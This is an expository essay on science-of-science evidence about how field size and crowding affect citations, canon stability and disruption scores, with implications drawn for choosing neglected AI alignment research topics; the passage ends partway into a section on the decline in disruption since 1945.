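# Field crowding, novelty and research impact: the bibliometric evidence and what it implies for neglected alignment topics

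## Field size, neglect and the kinds of research impact

The science of science is the quantitative study of who researches what, which earlier papers they build on, and which of their results other people take up. Most of it rests on publication records. People entering AI alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend), like almost any doctoral student, face a choice between popular topics with hundreds of researchers and little-studied ones with a handful. Common advice about where an extra researcher matters most is to lean towards the little-studied topics, because the best opportunities there are still open. Publication data measure a different quantity from the one this advice concerns, which is easy to miss when using the data to assess the advice, because both quantities are called "impact".

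### What the records contain

A bibliographic database stores an entry for each paper, with its authors, date, venue, references, and one or more subject categories. The reference lists matter most, since a reference in one paper is a citation for another. *SciSciNet* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) is a large open collection of this kind, with about 134 million publications joined by 1.59 billion references and sorted into 19 broad fields and 292 subfields. It also links papers to grants, patents, clinical trials and news stories. Its core is a database that Microsoft closed at the end of 2021, so later papers are missing.

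Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, define field size as the number of papers published in a field in a given year, which can be counted using subject categories and publication dates. *A Framework to Assess the Citation Performance of Complex Innovation Systems* points out that one could instead count researchers, budgets or grants. These measures can disagree, because a field with costly instruments can have a large budget but publish few papers. Paper counts vary enormously between fields. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* gives 231,756 papers for biology in 2010 and 5,684 for history.

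A topic is crowded when many people work on it at once relative to its open questions, or to the attention its readers can give. A large field can therefore be less crowded than a small topic. A field with 50,000 papers a year may have plenty of questions that nobody is working on, while an enzyme studied by forty teams may have none. Databases do not list open questions, so bibliometric studies (studies that count publications and citations) have to use size as a proxy for crowding. They also work at a coarse scale. Chu and Evans compare field-years with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 papers, whereas a person choosing a topic is often comparing groups of researchers small enough to fit in one lecture hall.

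### What a citation can and cannot show

A citation shows that one paper refers to another, but not why. The source may have supplied the method, or it may be cited only as background, for criticism, or because a reviewer insisted. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed researchers with papers from 2015 about two references each, and 9,380 respondents rated the influence of 17,154 references on a five-point scale. The scale ranged from references without which the paper would have been much the same to those that had motivated the whole project. Respondents rated about 54% of the references as having minor or very minor influence.

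Uninfluential citations make up a larger share of the citations to rarely cited papers, so halving every count would not correct for them. In the same survey, the estimated probability that a reference had major influence was 6.2% for a paper with a single citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Raw counts therefore understate the gap in influence between famous papers and obscure ones, though the ratings rely on citing authors' recollections, and they may remember a famous source as more important to them than it was.

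Teplitskiy and colleagues also ran an experiment within the survey, showing only some respondents, chosen at random, the reference's citation count. Those who saw the count gave lower ratings for quality, significance and novelty to papers in the bottom half of their field by citations. So a low count partly causes the low opinion that people take it to measure. This complicates any comparison between a topic with many readers and a topic with few.

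Citation counts are also hard to compare across fields, because citing habits differ. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* reports that for papers from 2009, the median number of citations after five years was 4 in computer science, 9 in biology and 13 in environmental science. The usual remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. This removes the difference in citing habits, but it also removes any real difference in achievement between fields, because every field then has an average of exactly 1. *Social Physics* (2026) also lists gaps in database coverage among the hazards of this kind of analysis, along with the fact that impact is not the same as quality.

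### Four things called impact

Impact most often means citations, either in total or within a window of five or ten years. It can also mean the chance of writing a hit paper, one in the top few per cent by citations. Lin and colleagues define a hit as a paper in the top 5% for its field and year, and also compute versions at 1% and 10%. Because this definition makes about one paper in twenty a hit in every field, whatever the field's size, it can be used to compare kinds of paper within a field but not to compare one field with another. Chu and Evans instead test whether a paper ever reaches the 0.1% most cited in its field, even for a year. A new paper has to displace old ones to do this, and the probability can vary with field size.

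A third meaning of impact is disruption, the degree to which later papers cite a work without citing what it built on. Researchers score this with a disruption index. They calculate all of these quantities by counting entries in reference lists.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. The table of papers that Lin and colleagues built has columns for citations, disruption, unusual combinations of sources, patents, tweets and much else, but it could not have one for counterfactual impact, because no one can observe what would have happened without a paper.

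Suppose one team publishes a result that gathers 500 citations, and a rival team would have published the same result four months later. Another team publishes a result that gathers only 20 citations, but nobody else would have found it for ten years. The first paper has more citations and very likely had a better chance of being a hit, yet it made its result available only four months sooner. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute (a former research group at Oxford), argues that the average value of research would be the right guide if work that nobody does now could never be done. Usually somebody does it later, so he proposes estimating how much further along the field will be at each future date because of work done today.

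### The argument from diminishing returns

Someone choosing a topic needs to know its marginal value, which is the good that one more researcher or dollar would do. A topic can have a higher average value per researcher than another topic but a lower marginal value. Suppose 300 people on a popular topic produce 600 units of value, and a 301st would raise the total to 600.1. Ten people on a small topic produce 10 units, and an eleventh would raise that to 10.8. The popular topic averages 2 units per person and the small one averages 1, but a newcomer would add eight times as much on the small one. The number of citations per paper in a field is a similar kind of average.

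80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on careers with social impact, uses a fruit tree to explain why marginal value might fall as a topic becomes more crowded. Pickers take the low fruit first, so each later meal takes more climbing. On this view, neglectedness, which is how few people or resources already go to a problem, is a sign that easier work remains.

The simplest way to put numbers on this is to let the value of the work on a topic grow with the logarithm of the number of people, N:

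V(N) = k ln(N)

where k measures how much the topic matters and how readily it yields to work. One more person adds k ln(N + 1) − k ln(N), which is close to k/N. On a topic with 10 people the newcomer adds about k/10. On a topic with 300 people, equally important and equally tractable, the newcomer adds about k/300. The difference is 30-fold. (Without the approximation it is 28.6.)

In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt derives the logarithm from a model of a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. In this model, the hard problems are on the whole no more valuable than the easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If five problems of equal value take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of work, and researchers solve the easiest first, the solutions arrive after a total of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 units. Each further solution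 requires roughly doubling all the work done so far, so the number of solutions grows roughly with the logarithm of the work. If people instead work on all the problems in parallel, returns fall off more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's toy examples, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of work cut marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would cut it by a factor of 2.

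The logarithmic law also has some historical support. Cotton-Barratt credits the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. That would make the total number of discoveries grow with the logarithm of resources. However, Cotton-Barratt claims the law only over a middle range and expects it to fail at the very start and very end of a field. He cites one study, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields but with the square root in new ones. On a square-root curve, one more person would add about 5.5 times as much to a field of 10 people as to a field of 300, instead of 30 times as much.

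Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work would bring, so whether two topics are "equally tractable" depends on the unit of work. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines tractability as the fraction of the remaining problem that people would solve if direct effort doubled. Under logarithmic returns, a doubling adds k ln(2) whatever the value of N, so two topics with the same k count as equally tractable. The framework multiplies tractability by the scale of the problem and by the percentage increase in resources that one more person represents. That increase is 10% for a group of ten and 0.33% for a group of 300, which accounts for the whole 30-fold difference.

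The result also depends on where one draws the boundary of a topic. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher, and Linda Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, proposes counting the people working on a particular solution instead of everyone working on the problem. If we divide the topic of 300 people into thirty approaches with ten people each, every approach looks as neglected as the small topic. But each approach has only a thirtieth of the value, and k/30 divided by 10 is still k/300. The narrower count changes the answer only if the people or the value are unevenly spread among the approaches.

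The 30-fold figure assumes that k is the same for both topics and that one logarithmic curve describes both a group of ten and a group of 300. It also assumes that N counts everyone whose work contributes, that the newcomer would be equally productive on either topic, and that the small number of people working on the neglected topic is not itself a sign of the topic's low value.

80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), an early statement of the case for neglect, gives more weight to that last assumption than the head count does. The *Neglectedness* page on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, credits the essay to Paul Christiano. His argument starts from a difference in values. Suppose society values a bundle of goods as much as ten units of X, where X might be a reduction in animal suffering. If society spreads its investments sensibly, the bundle and the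 ten units will cost the same to produce. Someone who cares about X ten times as much would trade the whole bundle for a single unit, but can get ten units for the price of the bundle. In general, caring K times more than society about an output makes work on it about K times as effective, all else equal.

Logarithmic returns connect the two arguments. Suppose society gives weight a to one topic and weight b to another, and people move between them until one more person would add equal value to either, judged by society's weights. Then a divided by the number of people on the first topic equals b divided by the number on the second, so the numbers of people are in the same ratio as the weights. If 10 people work on one topic and 300 on the other, society gives the smaller topic a thirtieth of the larger one's weight. A newcomer who thinks the topics equally important has a K of 30, the same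 factor as in the simple calculation, but one who shares society's weights gets no advantage from the smaller number of people.

### Comparing large fields with small ones

Comparing large fields with small ones in publication records gives only a correlation. Someone choosing a topic needs to know about causation, or how the same work would fare in a field of a different size. *Science of science* (2022), a handbook chapter from Leiden University, makes the general point that acting on a citation indicator means entering "causal territory". Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022), in *Twin Papers*, mention a randomised trial of open access, but note that most studies of what raises citations are observational and look only at correlations.

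Age is the most obvious confounder. Large fields tend to be old because most fields take decades to grow large. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans raise the possibility that a young field tries various lines of inquiry until it settles on a fruitful canon, the small set of most-cited papers that it then keeps citing, and that this canon may be what allows the field to grow. Maturity would then explain both the concentrated citations and the large size. Chu and Evans find that size still predicts a more stable canon after they account for the calendar year, but they grant that this does not rule out maturity as the explanation.

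*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, a study of 1.5 million preprints, found small teams of early-career researchers from dissimilar backgrounds in the first stages of a field. If small fields produce a different kind of paper, part of the reason may be that a different kind of researcher works in them.

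## How citations are shared out in large and small fields

The main evidence that new papers fare differently in large and small fields comes from Chu and Evans. They analysed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, and the 1.8 billion citations among them, using the Web of Science, a commercial citation database. The database sorts papers into 241 subjects, such as oncology or applied physics, and Chu and Evans treated each subject in each year as one observation. Their basic measure is how many citations a paper receives in a year from new papers in its own subject. Citations from other subjects do not count, so a statistics paper whose method only biologists use would appear to be rarely cited.

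### Overloaded readers and colliding ideas

One reason Chu and Evans expected attention to narrow as fields grow is overload. Readers who cannot keep up with a field stop weighing each new paper on its merits and place it by its relation to papers they already know. Reviewers do the same, so authors learn to present their work as an extension of something famous and to avoid ideas that are hard to present that way. Each new paper then adds citations mostly to works that already have many. *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (2017) contains a similar argument, that people use mental shortcuts to ration their attention, which makes citations unequal, and that the inequality increases as the literature grows. Its evidence is mainly that citations are very unequal (almost 70% of the papers in one physics collection had fewer than ten), which many other explanations would also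 predict.

The other reason is that new ideas interfere with each other's spread. Chu and Evans borrow a model from physics in which grains of sand fall onto a pile. If each grain settles before the next falls, the pile builds up to a state in which a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across its whole surface. If the grains fall too fast, small avalanches run into one another and none spreads far. A new idea normally spreads from a few specialists who cite it to the readers of their papers, and then to those readers' own readers. When hundreds of other ideas appear at the same time, it may never spread beyond the specialists.

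Overload would hurt unfamiliar work most, while collisions could also stop a conventional paper from becoming well known. Chu and Evans derive the same predictions from both mechanisms, so confirming the predictions does not show whether overload, collisions or both are responsible.

They make four predictions about attention. When a field publishes more papers in a year, a larger share of citations should go to the papers that already have the most. The list of most-cited papers should change less from one year to the next. A new paper should have a smaller chance of ever joining that list, and the few that do join should not get there by slowly gathering readers. (Chu and Evans also make two predictions about whether new papers displace the work they build on.)

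### What happens to attention as a field grows

Chu and Evans give the most detail for electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data. The table shows how the citations made in a year were divided among papers when the field was at three sizes. The top 1% includes the top 0.1%, and the last column is the remainder, calculated by subtraction.

| Papers published in the year | Top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% | Bottom half | Papers in between |
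|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% | about 68% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% | about 63% |

As the field grew tenfold, the top 1% of papers nearly doubled their share of citations and the top 0.1% nearly quadrupled theirs. Chu and Evans attribute the growing inequality to these papers, but the last column complicates that explanation. Between 10,000 and 50,000 papers a year, the bottom half's share fell by about 23 percentage points, while the top 1% gained only 3.3. Nearly all the rest went to papers in the upper half that ranked far below the canon. The change from 50,000 to 100,000 fits the theory better, because the top 1% gained another 4.8 points while the bottom half's share held steady and the share of the papers in between fell.

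Chu and Evans measure citation inequality in each field with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper receives them all. The coefficient rises with field size and reaches about 0.5 in the largest fields.

One measure of turnover in the canon is the rank correlation between the order of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and their order the next. It is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation is 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000.

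In very large fields, with about 100,000 new papers a year, the most-cited papers also receive on average as many citations each year as they did the year before. Annual citations fall by about 17% for papers just outside the top 1%, and by closer to a quarter for papers at the fifth percentile and below. In small fields, citations to the most-cited papers fall at much the same rate as citations to other papers.

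As predicted, a paper is less likely to ever reach the top 0.1% in its field if it is published in the same year as many others. This partly overlaps with the finding about the stable list. The top 0.1% is a fixed share of the field's papers, so when papers stay in it longer, fewer others can enter.

Among the papers that do get there, the median wait is 9 years in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and under one year in a field publishing 100,000. Chu and Evans take this as a sign that papers in large fields succeed at once or not at all, since a paper that people discover through other papers' reference lists needs years to build a readership. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from a straight line fitted to the subjects in 1980. The line falls by more than four years for each tenfold increase in field size, so it would give negative waiting times for fields publishing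 not much more than 100,000 papers a year.

Top papers in parts of computer science also gain citations faster than they used to. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the top fifth of computer vision papers once took 1,100 days on average to collect 100 citations and later took 400. However, papers in any field will reach a fixed target like 100 citations sooner when there are more papers to cite them. Chu and Evans avoid this problem by using a target that rises as the field grows.

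### How much of the pattern is due to size

The rank correlation is 0.49 higher in fields of 100,000 papers than in fields of 1,000, or about 0.245 for each tenfold increase in size. But this comparison mixes different subjects and decades. In their supplement, Chu and Evans compare each subject with itself at different sizes and remove changes shared by all subjects in the same year. The rise for a tenfold increase then drops to 0.09, a little over a third of the raw figure. On that estimate, a field whose correlation started at 0.25 would reach about 0.43 after growing a hundredfold, instead of 0.74.

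Time also raises the correlation independently of size, by 0.006 a year in a version of the same regression with a steady yearly trend. Fifteen years of ageing therefore has about the same effect as tenfold growth. Most subjects grow as they age, but in biochemistry and molecular biology the correlation between size and year is only 0.32, and Chu and Evans find similar citation patterns there. This makes it less likely that the size effect only reflects the passage of time, though a field's maturity could still be the cause.

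Another possible explanation is that researchers who trained when a field was small may have kept the habit of reading widely, while newcomers to a large field never acquired it. Chu and Evans check this in electrical engineering by following the same authors over time. When the field is ten times larger, the chances that a citation by the same author goes to a paper in the top 0.1% or in the top 1% are each about 2 percentage points higher, and the chance that it goes to one in the bottom half is about 2 points lower. In a separate comparison without the author control, the size of the field when an author started out mattered 16 to 30 times less than its size at the time of writing. So experienced researchers change their citing habits too, which fits the overload theory.

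These changes are modest compared with those in the table, where tenfold growth raised the share of the top 0.1% by 4.2 percentage points and the share of the top 1% by 8.1. Tracking the same authors and allowing for a yearly trend reduces the rise to a bit under half its size for the top 0.1% and about a quarter for the top 1%. The result also covers only one subject.

Chu and Evans state that their analysis cannot rule out other causes. Some later authors are less careful. *Below the Surface* (2026), a preprint on the resilience of science, cites the study for a mechanism that slows progress once a field passes a certain size. But Chu and Evans measured citations rather than progress, and they found gradual trends on a logarithmic scale, with no threshold.

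How long a paper stays at the top of the citation list also depends on what type of paper it is. Chu and Evans note that the most-cited article in molecular biology was published in 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, and they concede that nobody would call the field stagnant. That article describes a quick way to measure how much protein is in a sample. Laboratories will cite such a method for as long as they use it, whatever happens to the field's theories, and more laboratories means more citations. *It's all too much* (2021), an editorial in *Physics Today*, raises this explanation and rejects it for physics, because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not methods papers. One of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of the Nobel Prize for the blue LED. This is a fair reply for one journal, but the explanation could still hold in biology, where the most-cited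 paper describes a laboratory method. Telling a stagnant field from one with a popular measuring technique would require sorting the most-cited papers by type.

### Would small fields churn anyway?

A more basic problem with the turnover result is that small citation counts are noisy. If citations arrive independently of each other, a paper's citation count for a year will typically differ from its expected value, n, by about the square root of n. The typical error is about 32% for 10 expected citations and about 3% for 1,000. The leading papers in a small field have fewer citations than those in a large one, so their ranking would change more from year to year even if opinions of them stayed the same.

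Suppose one paper averages 12 citations a year and another averages 10. The second paper will get more citations than the first in about three years out of ten. If the averages are 1,200 and 1,000, the ratio is the same, but the second paper will get more citations only about once in 100,000 years.

This problem is familiar from research on rankings in general. *Stochastic equations and cities* (2023) describes conditions in which every item's score stays close to a steady value but the ranks keep changing, because the scores are too close together. *Dynamics of ranking* (2021), a study of turnover in 30 ranking lists, also points to evidence that a ranking's stability depends on the gaps between scores. Chu and Evans mention that natural fluctuations can disrupt citation rankings, but they control for subject and year, which does not remove the noise. When a subject grows, its top papers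 collect more citations, which reduces the noise and raises the correlation, so the 0.09 estimate has the same problem as the raw gap.

No published critique seems to have worked out how large this effect is, so what follows is only a rough calculation. Take a fixed set of 50 papers whose true citation rates never change, with average rate m and a spread (standard deviation) of 40% around that average. With purely random fluctuations, the correlation between one year's counts and the next is the variance of the true rates divided by that variance plus the average rate:

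correlation = 0.16m² / (0.16m² + m) = 0.16m / (0.16m + 1)

The correlation is 0.44 if the 50 papers average 5 citations a year and 0.97 if they average 200. So even if the canon never changes, noise can produce a difference of about 0.53, slightly more than the raw gap that Chu and Evans report.

The averages of 5 and 200 are invented, and the calculation uses citation counts instead of ranks. It also ignores the fact that each year's top 50 is a new selection, which would lower the correlation further in small fields, because some papers make the list through a lucky year. The calculation therefore shows only that noise could account for the gap. A direct test would take a large field, remove citations at random until its top papers had as few as those of a small field, and compute the correlation again. If it fell to about 0.25, noise would explain the whole gap without overload or collisions.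 This test needs citation counts for individual papers, which would have to come from the Web of Science. The data file that Chu and Evans have made public gives only the size, Gini coefficient and rank correlation of each subject in each year.

Luck must also explain part of Chu and Evans's finding that top papers fade in small fields but not in large ones. If all the papers in a field were equally good and could each be expected to get 2 citations a year, the top 1% in any given year would have about 6. The next year those same papers would average 2 again, a drop of two thirds caused only by luck. In a large field, the leading papers have too many citations for luck to explain, so their counts hold steady.

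### The counting problem in citation shares

Measures of inequality have a related weakness because they also depend on the total numbers of papers and citations. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, simulated fields in which the underlying inequality never changed. They sorted papers into four tiers and made a paper in the top 1% always 64 times as likely to attract a citation as a paper in the bottom 70%. They then varied only the totals, using real figures for 1996 to 2014. The Gini coefficient fell as the totals rose. When there are few citations to share among papers, many papers are bound to get none, which raises the coefficient.

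To correct for this, Kim and colleagues draw random samples from the larger years until the numbers of papers and citations match those of the base year, then compute the measure on those samples. In real data from four broad fields, the correction removed most of the apparent decline in inequality and most of the apparent differences between fields.

The bias that Kim and colleagues describe probably does not strengthen Chu and Evans's finding, even though it runs in the opposite direction, because Kim and colleagues include uncited papers and Chu and Evans probably do not. Most papers in a field get no citations in a single year, and it is hard to see how the bottom half could receive 43.7% of the total unless the uncited papers had been left out. Leaving them out reverses the bias. When citations are scarce, nearly every cited paper has exactly one, so the papers look almost equal. As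 citations become more plentiful, the popular papers get more of them than the rest, and the papers look less equal.

The size of this reversed effect can be estimated with the same four tiers by letting citations fall at random and counting only papers that receive at least one. If the average paper in the field gets 0.1 citations a year, the bottom half of the cited papers receives about 41% of all citations and the top 1% about 4%. If the average is 1 citation a year, the bottom half receives about 20% and the top 1% about 9%. The bottom half's share fell by a similar amount in electrical engineering as the field grew from 10,000 to 50,000 papers a year. This effect could explain that fall only if citations per paper also rose a great deal over the same period, and the published shares cannot confirm that they did.

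That explanation fits the later step, from 50,000 to 100,000 papers a year, less well. The bottom half's share of citations hardly changed, while the share of the top 0.1% rose from 3.5% to 5.7%. A scarcity of citations should affect the bottom of the distribution at least as much as the top, so this looks more like real concentration on a few papers. The comparison of the same authors over time does not settle the question, because it uses the same groups (top 0.1%, top 1% and bottom half), and any distortion in them could also affect it.

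### An independent check, and a rival cause

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) come closest to repeating Chu and Evans's study in *The Gerontocratization of Science*. They follow 16 disciplines from 1980 to 2019, mostly using OpenAlex, an open database. Most of these disciplines have between 75,000 and 210,000 papers over the forty years, or a few thousand a year, so they are small by Chu and Evans's standards. The researchers measure how far each year's 50 most-cited papers overlap with the previous year's, giving more weight to higher ranks. The overlap grew in every discipline. The papers that together receive 80% of a year's citations became a smaller share of all papers, and their average age rose by almost five years.

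Houssard and colleagues also find that canons have become more stable, using different data and a different measure. But they compare early years with late ones, and the disciplines grew in between. The leading papers' citation counts probably grew too, so the same objection about noise applies. The comparison also combines the effects of time and growth, so it cannot isolate the effect of size.

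Some of their findings fit poorly with the idea that readers are too overloaded to notice new work. In every discipline, the share of papers with no citations in their first two years fell over time, and new papers received more early citations on average. This may just reflect longer reference lists. Still, new papers in these growing disciplines were getting some attention, even if fewer of them came to be among the most cited.

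Kim and colleagues, by contrast, find that inequality was roughly stable in most fields after their correction, even though the fields grew quickly. They compare only papers published in the same year, over a two-year window, whereas Chu and Evans, and Houssard and colleagues, pool papers of all ages. The findings are compatible because established older papers could draw citations away from all new papers without making the new papers any less equal among themselves. This suggests that if concentration has increased, the increase is mainly between old papers and new ones.

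To look for a cause, Houssard and colleagues simulated a field in which new papers appear every year and each cites ten others. Each reference has a 0.8 probability of going to a paper that already has citations, chosen in proportion to its citations. Otherwise it goes to a recent paper that nobody has cited yet. All papers are equally good, and the rules never change. When the number of new papers grows faster, citations become more concentrated and the top of the citation ranking becomes more stable, even at the same total number of papers. This happens because the references that go to uncited papers are spread over so many of them that hardly any gets enough citations to compete with established papers.

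In this model, the stability of a field's most-cited papers depends on how fast the field is growing. A small topic that is growing fast could keep the same most-cited papers, while a large field that had stopped growing would have a less stable set than its size suggests. Chu and Evans instead attribute the stability to the number of papers itself. The two explanations are difficult to separate because large fields have usually grown, and Houssard and colleagues say that they have not measured how strong the growth effect is compared with other causes.

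### Why average citations depend on growth and not on size

Growth also affects how many citations the average paper receives, and here the reasoning is simple enough to do exactly. Imagine a closed field, in which papers cite only each other. Every paper has r references, and all of them go to papers published exactly L years earlier. If N(t) papers come out in year t and the field grows at a rate g, the papers of year t + L make r × N(t + L) references, which are shared among N(t) papers:

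mean citations = r × N(t + L) / N(t) = r(1 + g)^L

The size of a field doesn't change the average number of citations per paper, because a field with a hundred times as many papers makes a hundred times as many references, which are shared among a hundred times as many papers. With 20 references per paper and a lag of 3 years between publication and citation, the average paper in a field of constant size gets 20 citations, whether the field publishes 1,000 papers a year or 100,000. It gets 23 if the field grows by 5% a year, 68 if it grows by 50%, and about 15 if it shrinks by 10%. Only growth after a paper comes out raises this average, so an author who joins a fashionable topic just before people leave it gets no extra citations.

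Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, derive the equivalent result for the journal impact factor, which is the average number of citations made in one year to a journal's papers from the previous two years. They express a field's average impact factor as the product of four quantities: the number of new papers relative to the previous two years' output, the number of references per paper, the proportion of references that go to papers from those two years, and the proportion of these that go to journals in the database. A field that grows at a constant rate has a constant average impact factor, which is higher the faster the field grows.

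Among whole fields, though, growth makes little practical difference. Althouse and colleagues compared 88 fields and found that the growth term explained only 4.5% of the variation in average impact factor. References per paper explained 17%, and the proportion of references going to journals in the database explained 46%. Computer science had by far the highest growth term of the 50 largest fields in 2004, yet its average impact factor was 0.63, compared with 4.76 for molecular and cell biology. Its papers had short reference lists, and only about 27% of their references to recent work went to journals in the database.

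Growth explains so little because whole fields seldom grow fast. *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science* (2013) gives worked values for the growth term: 0.5 for a field of constant size, 0.538 at 5% growth a year and 0.654 at 20%. Average citations are therefore less than 8% higher at 5% growth than in a field of constant size, and 31% higher at 20% growth. A narrow new topic can easily double in two years, growing about 41% a year, and at that rate the increase in citations is no longer small. Its papers will have high citation counts even if they are no better than papers elsewhere. Narrow topics also exchange many citations with other topics. A small topic next to a large one can receive far more citations than the formula predicts if papers in the large topic start citing it, and far fewer if its own papers mostly cite the large topic.

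The formula also limits how much ordinary papers can lose when a canon takes a larger share of citations. Suppose the average is fixed at 20 citations per paper. If the top 1% of papers receives 8.6% of citations, as in electrical engineering at 10,000 papers a year, the other 99% average 18.5 each. If the top 1% receives 16.7%, the others average 16.8, about 9% less. (The real shares are for one year's citations, not a paper's lifetime, so this only gives a sense of scale.) The concentration that Chu and Evans describe greatly affects a paper's chance of becoming a classic but has little effect on the average number of citations outside the top 1%.

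The citation count of a field's most-cited paper is the one measure that clearly depends on the field's size. Citations have a long tail, so a larger field has more chances to produce a very highly cited paper, and more papers to cite it. If the chance of a paper getting more than c citations falls in proportion to 1/c², the top paper's count grows roughly with the square root of the number of papers, so a field a hundred times larger will have a top paper with about ten times as many citations. Each paper in the larger field still has the same chance of reaching 1,000 citations as one in the smaller field. Someone who compares two topics by their most famous papers will therefore tend to prefer the larger one, even if a typical paper does equally well in both.

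## Whether papers in large fields replace older work less often

Chu and Evans also predicted that new papers in large fields would displace older ones less often. Citation counts cannot test this, because a paper can be widely cited without replacing anything. Researchers may cite a new drug trial for decades alongside the older trial it confirmed. Chu and Evans therefore used the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017 and Wu, Wang and Evans adapted to scientific papers in 2019.

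### How the disruption index works

To score a paper, one collects every later paper, usually from the next five years, that cites either the paper itself or anything in its reference list. These later papers fall into three groups:

- n_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

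The index is then

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

The idea is that if a paper has made its sources obsolete, people who cite it will stop citing them, so n_i will be larger than n_j. If it has only added to its sources, people will cite them together. The third group, those who still cite the old sources but don't cite the new paper, appears only in the denominator, so it pulls the score towards zero whether the score is positive or negative.

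Suppose 20 later papers cite a paper alone and 10 cite it with one of its sources. If another 70 cite only the sources (n_k), D is 10/100, or 0.10. If 970 do, D is 10/1,000, or 0.01. In both cases, twice as many papers cite the paper alone as cite it with a source, but the score is ten times lower in the second. So if papers in a large field have a larger n_k, their positive scores will be lower but still positive.

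It is not obvious that a large field raises n_k. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, rewrite the formula so that n_k enters only through its ratio to the paper's own citations, n_k / (n_i + n_j). They argue that the numerator grows with the number of papers published times the length of their reference lists, and the denominator with the number of papers alone, so the number of papers cancels and only the length of reference lists remains. Their follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), uses a simulation to separate the effect of longer reference lists from that of more papers. Two sets of artificial citation networks grew identically for 107 periods. In one set, reference lists then kept getting longer, and the average score kept falling. In the other, the number of papers kept growing at the same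 rate but reference lists stopped growing at 34 entries, and the average score began to rise.

A field's size could still raise n_k through its most-cited papers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, point out that a few references receive most of the citations, so a paper's score depends mainly on how its own citations compare with those of its most-cited reference. In the example above, n_k could be 70 if that reference had 80 citations over the period, or 970 if it had 980. The most-cited papers in a large field have far more citations than those in a small one, while the average paper has about the same number. A paper that cites the leading paper of a large field, as most papers there do, would then score lower than one that cites the leading paper of a small field.

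### Disruption scores at three field sizes

Chu and Evans report the share of papers with a positive score and the share with a score of at least 0.0256, the cutoff for the top 5% of all papers in their data. The table gives both shares and the number of papers each implies.

| Papers published in the year | Share with D above 0 | Number | Share with D of 0.0256 or more | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
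| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The n_k problem could undermine the result for highly disruptive papers. The paper in the example, cited 20 times without its sources and 10 times with them, counts as highly disruptive only if n_k is at most 360, so it would qualify with an n_k of 70 but not 970. If large fields raise n_k because their classics are so heavily cited, this result partly repeats the earlier finding that those classics take a larger share of citations, and adds little independent evidence that new papers in large fields replace older work less often.

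The share of papers with a positive score avoids this problem, because the sign of D depends only on whether n_i is larger than n_j. But it depends heavily on the length of reference lists, because a later paper that cites the original counts towards n_j if it also cites even one of the original's references. Suppose a paper that cites the original has a 3% chance of citing each of the original's references, independently of the others. With 9 references, the average that Petersen and colleagues give for the 1960s, 76% of citing papers would cite none of them. With 23, the average for the 2000s, only 50% would. The typical score would fall from clearly positive to about zero without any change in how much people rely on older work. (The 3% is invented, and real citations are not independent, but any fixed chance gives the same pattern.) Chu and Evans's figures pool all subjects and years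 and do not adjust for reference lists, which lengthened over the decades in which most fields grew.

Even so, the table's numbers, if they are right, bear on marginal value more directly than anything in the previous section. The number of highly disruptive papers rises by 272 when a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers, and by 240 when it grows from 10,000 to 100,000. These steps are nearly equal, as they would be if returns were logarithmic. On a logarithmic curve, one more paper in a field of 1,000 adds about a hundred times as much to the count as one more in a field of 100,000. The number of papers with a positive score rises much faster, roughly with the 0.7th power of field size, so one more paper in the smaller field adds only about four times as much to that count. The size of the smaller field's advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of cutoff, and the hundredfold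 figure comes from the cutoff that n_k distorts. Both figures also assume that growth in a field causes the difference, which pooled data cannot establish.

### The decline since 1945

Most of the argument about the disruption index concerns change over time, but the same distortions affect comparisons between fields. Petersen and colleagues note that disciplines with more papers tend to have lower average scores in any given year, as they would expect if long reference lists and heavily cited sources lower the scores.

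In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk published an analysis in *Nature* of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Curry and Waltman (2026) report in *Disruption eruption* that the average disruption score of papers fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to nearly zero. They add that a recent White House policy paper on science cites the study. Critics have made two main objections.

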